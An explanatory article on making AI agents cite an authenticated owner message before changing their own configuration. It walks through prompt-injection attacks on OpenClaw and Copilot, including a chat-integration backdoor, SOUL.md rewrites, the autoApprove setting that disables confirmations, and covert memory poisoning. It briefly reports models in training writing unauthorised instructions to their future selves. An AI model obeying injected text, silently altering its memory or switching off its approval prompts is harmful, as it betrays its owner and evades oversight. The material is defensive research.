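# Requiring an authenticated owner message for every change an AI agent makes to its own configuration

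## What the requirement is and which attack it answers

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read files and messages, write to disk and take actions such as sending an email. Many agents can also edit the files and settings that govern their own later behaviour. Under a provenance requirement, the software around the model refuses any such edit unless the edit cites an authenticated message from the agent's owner that authorises it. The requirement is meant to stop text in a stranger's email or web page from becoming a lasting instruction to the agent.

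The software around the model, called the harness, assembles one long text, the context, for every run of the model. The context contains built-in instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The owner is the person or organisation entitled to change how the agent behaves. The owner's messages arrive through an owner channel, such as a chat account or a terminal, and go into the context along with the body of every email and web page the agent opens. Unauthenticated outside text can even end up inside the owner's message. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes this in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the fix moved contact names, contact-card fields and location labels out of the prompt body into a separate channel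 for untrusted metadata.

An agent's configuration is any stored state that shapes its later behaviour, including instruction files, memory, permissions and connected accounts. It persists after a session ends, while most of the context is lost. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *System prompt*, the harness rebuilds the system prompt for every run using files in the agent's workspace. These include AGENTS.md, which holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md, which OpenClaw describes as the place for persona, boundaries and tone. A hostile line in SOUL.md is therefore loaded again in each later session, among the agent's own instructions and with nothing to show that it came from an outsider.

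### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while doing something else, and the agent follows them as if its owner had given them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as outside text gaining influence over the agent's behaviour although its source has no legitimate authority to direct the system. The attacker never has to talk to the agent, whereas in a direct injection a hostile user types the instructions in.

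Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they predict the next token from all the text so far, with no enforced separation between commands and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which an entry in a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. Training a model to favour its instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes a successful prompt injection less likely, but David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

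The same post calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its home directory, where it kept a statistics file, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite it. The code that wrote the output was correct, but the compiler had authority from both the user and its own permission, and it had no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. An agent that reads its owner's mail has the same problem. It is also more vulnerable, because a paragraph of text can give it a new aim, whereas the compiler could only do what its code specified.

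Tymshare first addressed the problem by adding a system call that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using for a particular file. A provenance requirement for configuration changes is similar. The agent names the message whose authority it claims, and code outside the model checks the claim. Hardy was not happy with Tymshare's fix because some applications needed more than two authorities, files were not the only thing worth protecting, and the changes spread through the system. He preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both designate a file and carry permission to write to it. A check that covers many kinds of configuration is likely to run into some of the problems he describes.

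### The OpenClaw demonstration

Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* shows what an attacker gains from a configuration edit. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, reported the work on 4 February 2026. The set-up is an ordinary office one in which an employee runs OpenClaw on a work computer, instructs it through the company's Slack, and connects it to Google Workspace so that it can read mail and documents.

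The attacker supplied a document that opened with normal business text and carried an injection further down, the wording of which Zenity Labs withheld. While processing the document, the agent added a chat integration that the employee had not asked for. The integration was a Telegram bot that the attacker had created beforehand, and the agent also put the attacker's account on the list of accounts whose messages it would accept. The attacker could then message the bot to make the agent find files on the machine, copy their contents out and delete them, without using the document or Slack again.

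The researchers next used the new channel to have the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote SOUL.md every two minutes with instructions to fetch further orders from a server the attacker controlled. Removing the Telegram bot then no longer ended the compromise. Finally, the researchers had the agent install a conventional remote-control program on the computer. The attack used only OpenClaw's intended features and no software flaw.

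A provenance requirement that covered chat integrations would have stopped this attack at its first step, provided the agent could not bypass the check. The employee had sent no message about a Telegram bot, so the agent would have had nothing suitable to cite. The requirement would have been much weaker against the later steps. Once the attacker's account is on the list, a harness that treats every listed account as the owner will authenticate the attacker's messages too. The Windows task changed SOUL.md on disk without going through the agent, so a check on the agent's edits would never have run. Catching those writes requires permissions on the file itself, or a comparison with an approved copy when the harness loads it.

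MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the general technique as AML.T0081, *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, in *ATLAS* (2020), its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The attacker changes an agent's configuration files so that the malicious change outlasts a single agent and affects every agent that shares the files. Examples include rewriting the system prompt, replacing knowledge sources, altering the settings of connected tools and switching off the step at which a human approves risky actions. The entry dates from September 2025 and is graded "Demonstrated" for maturity, while some neighbouring entries have the higher grade "Realized".

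An investigation of OpenClaw by MITRE (2026) covers a second route to the same result. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious web page to make the agent run a script, which planted instructions in its future system prompts. In February 2026, MITRE listed the mitigations for modification of agent configuration as "Still Under Investigation". It also found that OpenClaw stored web scrapes, user commands and the output of third-party add-ons identically in memory, with no trust levels. Nobody could later work out from such a memory whether an instruction came from the agent's owner.

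### The rule and its four conditions

Let *e* be a proposed edit to the configuration and *m* the message that the agent cites for it. The gate, a check in the harness and outside the model, accepts or refuses *e* by this rule:

> allow(*e*, *m*) ⟹ intact(*m*) ∧ from-owner(*m*) ∧ valid(*m*) ∧ authorises(*m*, *e*)

The gate may allow an edit *e* only if the message *m* that *e* cites is intact, came from the owner, is still valid, and authorises *e*. The gate immediately rejects any edit that cites no message.

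An example makes the conditions easier to keep apart. Mara has an assistant that reads her email and calendar and takes instructions from her account. Four messages reach it from there:

- *m1*: "keep replies under 100 words from now on"
- *m2*: "yes, go ahead", in answer to a question about her calendar
- *m3*: a supplier's email, which Mara forwards with the words "please handle this"
- *m4*: a message that a thief sends from her account

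In addition, a stranger's email asks the assistant to add a new contact channel.

*Intact* means the text the gate checks against is the same text that arrived. If the agent could edit its stored copy of *m1* to also mention a new contact channel, the other three checks would offer no protection.

*From the owner* means that Mara sent the message through an owner channel. The stranger's email fails this test even if it has her name at the top and bottom. *ROPE* (2026), a defence against indirect prompt injection, relies on the same distinction. In its threat model, an attacker can claim any identity in the text of a message but cannot forge a signed or authenticated source, as long as the software checks the signature properly.

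*Valid* means that the message is still in force. Mara wrote "from now on" in *m1*, so it holds until she withdraws it. Her "yes, go ahead" authorized only one calendar change, and the assistant cannot reuse it as a general permission.

*Authorises* is the only condition that relates the message to the edit. Suppose the stranger's email has steered the assistant into proposing to add the contact channel, citing *m2* seconds after Mara sent it. The message is intact, written by Mara and fresh, but the edit must still fail because she was answering a question about her calendar.

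Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who sent a message, from authorisation, which settles what the message permits. A gate that checks only authentication will accept any edit as long as the owner has recently sent a message, and agents get messages from their owners all day. *m3* is harder than *m2* because Mara wrote "please handle this", the supplier wrote nearly everything else, and the gate has to determine how much of the supplier's text her request authorises.

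Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, traced a case of this kind through OpenClaw's source code. An attacker emails a harmless-looking tip about a "daily health-check" that contains a web address. The agent summarises the email in a memory note. Days later the owner asks the agent to set up the health-check from that email, and the agent creates a scheduled job that reports to the attacker's address. OpenClaw lets only the owner use its scheduling tool, and the owner did make this request, so authentication succeeds. But the address came from the attacker. The owner sees the name of the tool call and cannot trace the address back to the email's sender.

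Maloyan and Namiot propose the published remedy most similar to the requirement. The owner issues an attestation that contains a fingerprint of one exact action, an expiry time, a single-use number and the issuer's identity. The fingerprint covers the action's arguments, including the destination address, so the approval is valid only for that action. This is stricter than the formula's fourth condition, since *m1* is an ordinary sentence and contains no fingerprint of any edit. It is also more work for the owner, who has to approve each action separately. Maloyan and Namiot present a design with a proof and a partial implementation, and they leave measuring attacks to later work.

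*ROPE* also separates integrity from authorization, but it uses "authorization" more narrowly, to mean that a value comes from a source the user has explicitly authorized. The rule above requires more than an authorized source, since Mara is always one and *m2* still does not permit a new contact channel.

### Why the check sits outside the model

A developer could instead ask the model to obey the rule in its system prompt. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) tested such prompts on an agent with a tool for editing its own settings, using ordinary requests and no injections. With no protection, a frontier model saved a change to one of its protected limits on 25 of 72 requests. One request, which named no setting, was to make the agent reachable from a laptop on the same wifi. In 5 of 6 trials, the model opened the agent to the local network.

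A prompt that listed the protected settings by name worked on requests that used those names. The model saved a protected change in none of 36 such requests, compared with 17 without the prompt. The prompt did not help when requests only described a goal, where the model saved protected changes in 10 of 36 with the prompt and 8 without it. With a check in code, no protected value reached the file in 167 cases across the frontier model and a small one. That result follows from how the code works. The more useful finding is that the models attempted a protected change in 65 of those cases, which shows that the check had something to stop.

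The configuration tool could not distinguish the owner from a stranger, so Hossain and Mahmud's check refused these changes to everyone, and an owner who wanted one had to edit the file by hand. The provenance requirement would supply evidence of who is asking, so a gate could allow the owner's changes and still block a stranger's. It would not remove the other limit they report. Their guarantee covers only writes through the one tool, and an agent with a command shell can rewrite the file directly.

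### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

Cryptography supplies evidence for the first two conditions. Three tools are enough to follow the rest of the subject.

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Changing one letter of *m1* produces a completely different hash, and for a sound function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. If the harness records the hash of *m1* on arrival, somewhere the agent cannot write, it can later recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed. But computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can compute one for a forged message, and a hash alone is no evidence of who wrote the text.

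A message authentication code, or MAC, adds a secret key. Software combines the message with the key to produce a short tag, and nobody can feasibly make a valid tag without the key. A correct tag shows that the message is unchanged and that someone with the key made the tag. Checking a tag requires the same key as making one, so if the agent can read the key from a file, it can forge messages from Mara.

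A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Mara's phone signs with a private key that never leaves the phone, and the harness verifies with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. An intruder who reads everything on the harness's machine still cannot sign as Mara. (An intruder who can rewrite the harness can simply remove the check.)

None of the three proves that a message is recent. An old copy of *m2* still verifies, so establishing validity requires expiry times, records of withdrawal or single-use numbers. They also cannot show who was holding the phone. The formula is about facts, but the gate can check only evidence of them, so the thief's message, *m4*, may pass every test of origin the gate can run even though Mara did not send it.

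### Harm that leaves the configuration unchanged

Suppose the stranger's email asks the assistant to send out Mara's tax return instead of adding a contact channel, and the assistant does so. No setting has changed, so the gate has nothing to check. The Hacker News describes work by Varonis Threat Labs on what its researchers call agent phishing, in which a believable request reaches the agent through a normal channel. Such an attack need not touch the configuration.

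Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, propose a broader rule that every action an agent takes must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The provenance requirement applies this rule only to configuration edits. It is far easier to enforce because edits are rarer than actions in general, but it leaves the tax return exposed. Even the broader rule does not prevent every leak, because an action the user requested, such as emailing a bug report to a colleague, can include passwords that the agent picked up along the way. Qu and colleagues therefore add a separate property for the flow of data.

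The requirement can also miss a change in behaviour that needs no new edit to the agent's configuration. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), someone other than the owner got an agent to store in its memory file a link to a "constitution" for the agent, an online document that the same person could still edit. The requirement would have applied only once, when the agent saved the link. If the owner had approved the link, every later change to the document would have reached the agent without another edit to the memory file.

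## Choosing which changes need an owner message

The linked constitution was part of that agent's configuration even though it was an online document, and a builder who listed only the files in the agent's workspace would have missed it. A gate checks only the edits routed through it. The builder therefore starts by listing everything that shapes the agent's later behaviour, then decides who may change each item and on what evidence.

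### Drawing up the inventory

A change needs an owner message if the harness will load it into later sessions or if it affects what the agent may do.

The simplest way to answer the first question is to start a fresh session, save the whole context the harness assembles, and trace each passage to its source. The builder should repeat this for a scheduled run, which may load different files. OpenClaw, for example, keeps the instructions for its periodic background runs in HEARTBEAT.md. Notes the agent finds by searching a memory store will not appear in a fresh context, so the builder also has to list every store the agent's memory tools can read and every outside document a saved link points to.

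The list should also include the summaries a model writes so it can continue a long task that has outgrown its context. OpenAI disclosed in September that some models in training had put unauthorised instructions into such summaries with no attacker involved, and that it had found 27 suspect summaries in a single training run (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*).

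The saved context is little help with the second question, because the model may never see the relevant settings. The builder has to check the harness's program files and its settings for permissions, accepted accounts, schedules and isolation from the rest of the machine. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw's code as of February 2026. OpenClaw's main session runs unsandboxed by default, usually with all the privileges of the person who started it, and can reach OpenClaw's own source code. The paper concludes that an injection could in theory rewrite the configuration or the code and switch off security features one after another.

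Next to each entry, the builder lists every tool the agent could use to write to it. This would expose a gap like the one in Hossain and Mahmud's check, which didn't cover the command shell.

Each entry then goes into one of three classes:

- **Locked:** the agent may never edit it. The owner changes it by hand, through a route the agent cannot use.
- **Gated:** the agent may edit it if it cites an owner message that passes the gate.
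- **Free:** the agent may edit it at will, but the text has no authority. No edit can cite it, and it cannot grant a permission.

A good way to classify a configuration entry is by the harm a single wrong edit could do. An entry should be locked if the edit could disable the gate or let someone forge the evidence the gate relies on. It should be gated if the edit could plant a lasting instruction or a trusted fact, or give the agent access to something new. Unclassified entries stay locked, because software updates add settings that did not exist when the builder made the list.

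| State | Example | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The switch that approves every tool call automatically | Locked | One edit removes all later questions to the owner |
| Owner accounts | The list of accounts whose messages count as the owner's | Locked | Anyone on the list can write messages that pass the gate |
| Connected accounts | A second calendar, a new chat integration | Gated | The agent gains a new source of text or a new way to send data out |
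| Identity files | SOUL.md, AGENTS.md | Gated | The harness loads them as the agent's own instructions |
| Memory | MEMORY.md, a searchable store of facts about the owner | Gated | Later sessions treat the entries as true |
| Scheduled tasks | A daily check of the inbox | Gated | The task runs when the owner is not there |
| Skills | A folder with instructions and scripts for looking up an address | Gated, plus a review of the code | The scripts can run without the model reading them |
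| Working notes | Drafts, daily notes, summaries of long tasks | Free | The agent needs them constantly, and most are soon useless |

Connected accounts and owner accounts are in different classes, although both are lists of accounts. Mara can reasonably ask her assistant to connect a second calendar, and the gate can compare the edit with her request. If the assistant could add an account to her list of owner accounts, one mistaken acceptance would let a stranger authorise everything else.

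ClawHub's *Agent Provenance*, a skill that OpenClaw users can install from a public registry, also sorts files, but by author. The agent changes human-authored files, such as SOUL.md, only when the user explicitly tells it to. It freely writes agent-authored files, such as daily notes and files on current projects. A start-up file that OpenClaw deletes after first use is classed as transient. Files such as AGENTS.md have mixed authority, with policy from the user and procedures from the agent. MEMORY.md is also mixed, and ClawHub recommends keeping it under 3 KB and limiting it to pointers and active constraints, because every session's system prompt includes it.

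Sorting by author can fail for project files, because the agent writes them without asking but the skill treats them as the authoritative record of a project. If the agent copies a line from a stranger's email into its notes, that line could then be treated as authoritative. A file that mixes the owner's authorised lines with the agent's notes also needs two rules, which is awkward to enforce. It is easier to split the file into one part for authorised lines, where changes need an owner message, and another for the agent's own notes, where they don't.

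One rule in the skill would suit free state well. If the agent has written itself a goal and the user has not touched it for 14 days, the agent asks whether the goal still holds. But no code enforces the skill's instructions, so the model may ignore this rule, as it may ignore any rule in a prompt.

### Why approval settings come first

Many agents ask a human for approval before they run a command. The setting that turns off these requests is stored like the rest of the agent's state, so an agent that can write to it can run all later commands without approval.

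GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had this flaw in 2025. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security research blog, describes the flaw in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. In agent mode, Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved the changes to disk immediately. Adding the line `"chat.tools.autoApprove": true` to one file in that folder, `.vscode/settings.json`, switched off all confirmations. The setting was experimental, but ordinary installations included it.

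The attacker places an injection in something Copilot will read, such as a source file, a web page or a bug report. The injected text first has Copilot add the line to the settings file, which lets Copilot run shell commands without asking the user for approval. It then has Copilot run one. In the basic demonstration, the command opened the calculator. The researcher then had Copilot download malware and connect the machine to a remote control server.

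The researcher reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Some weeks later, Microsoft replied that it was already tracking the issue, and it fixed the flaw in its August updates. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, the public record of the flaw, classes it as command injection and rates its severity as high, at 7.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the affected product as Visual Studio 2022 from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12.

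A gate on the settings file would have refused the edit, because no developer had sent a message about turning confirmations off. Locking the setting is still better, because a gate that has to judge whether a message authorises an edit will sometimes judge wrongly. A wrongly accepted memory entry leaves the owner with one bad entry to find, but a wrongly accepted change to this setting means the agent stops asking for confirmation at all. The lock is also little trouble for the owner, since people rarely change such settings and can do it themselves.

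Embrace The Red describes other files that an inventory of Copilot's own settings would have missed. Copilot could write to `tasks.json`, which is another way to run code, and could add malicious MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. Developers also often run several agents in one project folder, so one agent can rewrite another's configuration, for example by adding a dangerous command to its list of permitted commands. For a coding agent, the locked class should therefore include the approval settings of every other agent that shares the folder.

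The post's preferred remedy is for a person to approve each file change before it happens, which works only if the person can see what they are approving. Eykholt and colleagues tested a proprietary assistant for GitHub issues whose developers treated a user's tag on an issue as consent to any action by the agent. The testers hid instructions in a link with no visible text, so the rendered page looked harmless while the model received the raw text, including the instructions. A gate that asks the owner to confirm an edit should therefore show the exact text it will save.

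### What a poisoned entry does

The inventory's middle class depends on how much harm one bad entry can do. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured this on a live copy of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe in test mode, and the files on a Mac Mini. Their benchmark, CIK-Bench, divides an agent's stored state into capability (skills), identity (SOUL.md, AGENTS.md, IDENTITY.md and the owner's profile in USER.md) and knowledge (MEMORY.md). Some of the knowledge attacks, however, only planted a false statement earlier in the same conversation.

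Six of the 12 scenarios leak private data: access keys, customer records, the owner's location, a passport scan, work emails and psychiatric notes. In the other six, the agent does something hard to reverse, such as refunding all recent charges, cancelling every subscription, sending a false contract termination or deleting its own workspace. In most attacks, the researchers got poisoned content into the agent's stored state in one session, then triggered the harm with an ordinary-sounding request in a later one. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without first asking for confirmation or clarification. The researchers ran each model through 88 cases, five times each.

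| Poisoned state | Average | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Identity | 64.3% | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Capability | 68.3% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |
| Knowledge | 74.4% | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |

Poisoning raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, depending on the kind of state. Even for Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, the rate more than tripled. A false statement of fact can be enough. In one knowledge attack, the attacker has the agent record in MEMORY.md that the business regularly issues batches of refunds. When someone later requests "the usual refund pass", the agent issues the refunds without asking for confirmation. Without the false memory, it treats the same request as a significant financial action and asks first.

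Memory was also easy to write to. The models accepted between 75% and 100% of attempts to change MEMORY.md, and 65.4% to 96.2% for identity files. When the researchers put the poisoned text in place before each run, false memories led to the harmful action in an average of 90.8% of runs across the four models, compared with about 80% for identity files. A builder who requires an owner message for changes to SOUL.md because of how that file can affect the agent has at least as much reason to require one for MEMORY.md.

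Skills are different because they include code. Opus 4.6 acted on hostile instructions in a skill's documentation in only 3.3% of runs, but it ran hostile scripts in every run because it did not inspect them first. In one case, the skill looked up an internet address as described while a hidden command deleted the agent's workspace. The owner may well have asked for that skill, and her message would authorise the installation without showing what the script does, so the table adds a code review. The gate can also record a hash of the reviewed version so that the approval does not carry over to a changed script.

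Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5. Each added text for the model to read: safety facts in MEMORY.md, cautionary principles in AGENTS.md, or a skill called GuardianClaw with a checklist to go through before any consequential action. The attack success rate after memory poisoning fell from 89.2% to 35.8% with the facts, 55.0% with the principles and 17.5% with the checklist. Attacks using hostile skills still succeeded in 63.8% of runs with the checklist and in over 75% with either of the other two defences.

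The first item on that checklist is close to a provenance requirement. It tells the agent to check that the action traces back to a clear, specific instruction from the owner, and to ask for confirmation if the only basis is a stored note or an inferred habit. The skill worked well only when the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the model did not use it unprompted, and memory poisoning succeeded in 71.7% of runs.

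### Why a lock that ignores provenance stops everything

The same study tested protecting the files themselves with a passage in AGENTS.md that told the agent to show the user any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing. It compared the attack prompts with benign ones of the same structure, such as requests to record a refund policy or a contact's details. The figures below are the share of prompts after which the agent had changed the file.

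| Prompts | Protection | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | None | 92.6% | 89.5% | 97.4% | 68.4% |
| Attack | On | 16.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Benign | None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Benign | On | 13.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 10.0% |

On average, the protection cut attack writes from 87.0% to 5.0% and legitimate updates from 100% to about 6%. With it on, 95% of the attack prompts and about 94% of the legitimate ones failed. The abstract gives 97% for blocked injections, which seems to be the drop for GPT-5.4 alone, from 97.4% to zero. On Sonnet 4.5, a slightly larger share of attacks than of legitimate updates got through.

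Wang and colleagues call this a tradeoff between evolution and safety, and it is hard to avoid for a lock of this kind. Suppose the proposed entry is "refunds go out every Friday". This is a useful fact if it came from Mara, but it may be part of an attempted theft if it came from a stranger's email. The text is identical in both cases, so a rule based only on the edit has to treat them the same way. Making that rule stricter blocks more useful entries as well as harmful ones, and relaxing it lets more of both through. The rule from the previous section takes the cited message *m* as well as the edit *e*, so it can accept Mara's entry and refuse the stranger's.

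The test probably overstates how much the agent lost. The researchers checked whether the file had changed, so an update still waiting for the owner's approval presumably counted as blocked. Most of those updates could still have gone through once the owner answered. On this reading, the 94% mainly measures how often the agent would have stopped to ask.

The study also does not show how a provenance gate would perform. The test harness delivered its prompts over Telegram, a channel that owners use. A gate could have accepted the benign prompts without asking anything further, since "note our refund policy" is itself an authorisation. It might have accepted the attack prompts for the same reason. The attack prompts are more like messages from a stolen account than instructions hidden in an email.

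### Whether memory counts as configuration

Builders will be most tempted to exempt memory from the requirement. Having to cite an owner message before noting a preference seems to defeat the purpose of memory, and most memory entries look like facts rather than instructions. OpenClaw's security policy also excludes prompt injections that write to memory. The Hacker News reports that the policy treats prompt injection as something to fix only if it crosses a boundary such as an authorisation, an approval or a sandbox, and an injection that makes the agent use its own memory tool crosses none of these.

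Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, attacked that tool through email. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, has 108 cases. Each contains an inbox of harmless emails and one hostile email, a false memory for the agent to save, and an ordinary question, asked in a later session, to test whether the memory has taken effect. In one case the false memory is that the owner's daily limit on Zelle, an American payment service, has gone up to $10,000. The agent uses a real email skill to fetch the mail from a real mail server.

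The researchers trained a small language model called MemGhost to write the hostile emails. They built a local imitation of a personal agent and rewarded the model when its email got the agent to save the false memory without mentioning it in the visible reply. Saving to a file that the agent loads in every session earned full credit, and saving to notes that it has to retrieve earned a fifth of that. They trained MemGhost on 52 of the cases and tested it on the other 56, writing one email per case with no feedback from the agent under attack.

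An attack counted as a full success if the agent saved the memory, didn't mention doing so and later acted on it. MemGhost's success rates against the two main targets were highest in background mode, where a scheduler starts the run and the owner may see no message. It succeeded in 87.5% of the test cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. When the user had asked for the inbox check and could read the reply, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Emails that plainly asked the agent to save something without mentioning it failed every time on both models.

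How often the agent saved the false memory is more relevant to designing a gate, because saving is the step a gate can block. In background mode, the rate was 96.4% for GPT-5.4 and 73.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The rate at which saved memories then misled the agent slightly overstates the attack's success, because Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidate cases and kept only those in which a false memory, planted directly, misled GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw.

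Even so, the Zelle entry is configuration by the definition this requirement uses, because it persists and shapes the agent's later behaviour. It contains no order, but it changes what the agent tells its owner about her money. The kind of storage makes little difference. When Zhang and colleagues replaced all file-based memory with Mem0, a database that the agent searches by meaning, the background attack still succeeded in 85.7% of cases on both OpenClaw and another agent, Hermes. Requiring an owner message for changes to MEMORY.md but not to the database would leave the database open to the same attack.

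The study also tested defences that look for suspicious text or behaviour. A filter for incoming email missed about 92% of the attacks. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content saved the false memory in about half the cases. In another test, the user asked the agent to report everything it had checked and done. The attack's full success rate on OpenClaw fell to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the memory in 67.9% of cases. An attentive owner would usually have learnt of the false entry only after it was saved, and during a background run nobody is there to read the report.

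Zhang and colleagues recommend provenance tags, confirmation for sensitive writes, separating content from memory, and logs. They did not test a gate that requires an owner message. In principle, it would work well in background mode, where the owner's only message is a standing instruction to check the inbox. That instruction does not authorise a new payment limit, and a hostile email asking for one is not an owner message.

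OpenClaw objected that the study did not use the arrangement its guidance recommends for untrusted mail, in which a separate reader agent with no memory, file or shell tools passes on only a summary. Whether such a summary is safe depends on how the main agent treats text derived from a hostile email. OpenClaw also pointed out that the study left out Claude Opus, which the researchers had excluded because of its cost. The original tests began with the email already in the inbox. Zhang later told The Hacker News that the team had also sent the emails through ordinary Gmail delivery, and that in more than half the cases the agent still wrote the false entry to memory without notice or confirmation. OpenClaw said it was considering provenance, audit logs and confirmation prompts for memory writes that come from external content.

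### Broad or narrow coverage

A narrow rule would require an owner message for changes to permissions, accounts, schedules, skills and identity files, but not for changes to memory. Owners would hardly notice it, since these settings and files change rarely and usually because someone asked. But attacks on memory had the highest average success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, and the rule would have stopped MemGhost only when the agent saved the false memory in an identity file.

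Broad coverage also requires an owner message for every memory write. The file-protection figures give some idea of how many updates would have to wait if the agent asked each time, and people stop reading questions that come too often. The agent should have to ask less often than those figures suggest, though. When Mara writes "remember that I'm vegetarian", the agent can cite that message and save the entry without asking. It has to ask only about things it picked up without being told to remember them.

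Not all of those unasked observations should go into free notes. In the Mem0 result, false memories caused harm even though the agent had to search for them. "Without authority" limits what the gate and the tools will accept, but the model can still treat a note as true. Free notes are acceptable for drafts and half-finished work, but are a poor place for a payment limit, a supplier's bank details or a doctor's instructions. The gate should cover such entries wherever the agent stores them.

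A builder could cut the number of questions further by basing the requirement on what the agent has read in the current run. While the context contains only owner messages and gated state, the agent can write to memory without a citation. Once it has opened an email or a web page, or loaded a free note from a run that did, it needs one. This rule would have covered every MemGhost attack, because each arrived in an email that the agent opened. Neither group of researchers tested such a rule, and how many questions it would save depends on the agent's job. A coding assistant that works mostly on its owner's own files might seldom need to ask. Mara's assistant, which is the kind of agent that MemGhost attacked, opens strangers' mail all day and would need a citation for nearly every entry.

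## Storing the owner's messages so that they can be verified

The agent cites an owner's message by giving the gate an identifier for its stored copy. The gate can rely on that copy only if the harness recorded who sent the message and the agent could not have changed the copy. Both conditions depend on what the harness does after the message arrives and before the model next runs.

### From arrival to lookup

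Mara types *m1*, "keep replies under 100 words from now on", into a chat app. The app's servers send the text to the harness with the sending account's identifier, a time and other details such as a display name. The harness first checks that the delivery came from the chat service, usually with a secret or signature that the service provides. It then compares the account identifier with the locked list of owner accounts. It ignores the display name, which any sender can set to "Mara", and any statement in the text about who wrote it.

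If the account is on the list, the harness writes a record to the message store before it puts the text into the model's context. It places the record's identifier beside the text so that the agent can cite the record. If the agent saved the message instead, an injection from earlier in the session could change what it saved.

Text from anyone other than the owner needs to be stored under a different label or not stored. In February, MITRE found no trust levels in OpenClaw's memory, but OpenClaw's documentation now describes four origin classes for stored passages: owner, agent, untrusted and system. OpenClaw stores the class separately from the passage's text, so nothing written in a passage can raise its trust level. OpenClaw never assigns the "owner" class by default.

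When the agent later proposes an edit and cites *m1*, the gate looks up the identifier, checks the proof and retrieves the text with its sender and channel. The gate must use this copy and ignore any quotation the agent supplies. The identifiers don't have to be secret. If a stranger's email includes a real identifier, the lookup returns what Mara wrote, and if the identifier is invented, it returns nothing.

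Chat apps also let people edit messages. If Mara changes "100" to "200" an hour later, the harness should keep *m1* and store the new text as a separate message marked as its replacement. Overwriting *m1* would destroy the evidence for a configuration change the agent had already made.

### The record for one message

The table shows a full record for *m1*. A nonce is a number that software uses only once, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function.

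| Field | Value for *m1* | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | msg_0817 | The gate would have to search for a message resembling the agent's quotation |
| Content hash | The SHA-256 hash of the text | Someone could swap the text unnoticed if it is stored apart from the record |
| Sender | Account 4471, on the owner list | Any message in the store could count as Mara's |
| Channel | Chat app, private conversation with the assistant | A remark to a group or another agent could pass as an instruction to this one |
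| Time received | 5 October 2026, 09:14:03 UTC | The gate could not tell which of two conflicting instructions came later |
| Expiry | 6 October 2026, 09:14:03 UTC | A forgotten message could authorise an edit months later |
| Nonce | A random 128-bit number | A copy of the message could pass as a new message |
| Proof | A MAC or signature over all the other fields | Anyone who can write to the store could invent or alter a record |

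The proof has to cover every other field. If it covered only the text, someone could change the sender or expiry date of a genuine message and the proof would still be valid.

The harness applies a default expiry even to an instruction that says "from now on", because it writes the record before anything has interpreted the text. The expiry limits how long the agent may cite *m1* for a new edit. The agent needs to cite it only once, to save the preference, which then stays in force until Mara withdraws it. If she does, the harness stores her withdrawal as a separate record that names msg_0817, and the gate checks for withdrawals before anything else.

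Some messages need one more field. For example, *m2* contains only "yes, go ahead", so its record should include the identifier of the question Mara was answering.

The harness computes the hash and the proof over bytes, and two programs can write the same record as different bytes. One might put the sender before the channel, add spaces, or store "é" as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Any of these would change the hash of an unaltered record and cause the gate to refuse a genuine message. A canonical encoding prevents this by giving each record only one written form. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) sets out rules for such an encoding in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Under these rules, the software sorts field names at every level, removes spaces and line breaks outside the values, converts accented characters to one standard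 form, leaves lists in their original order, and writes decimal numbers in the shortest form that preserves their value.

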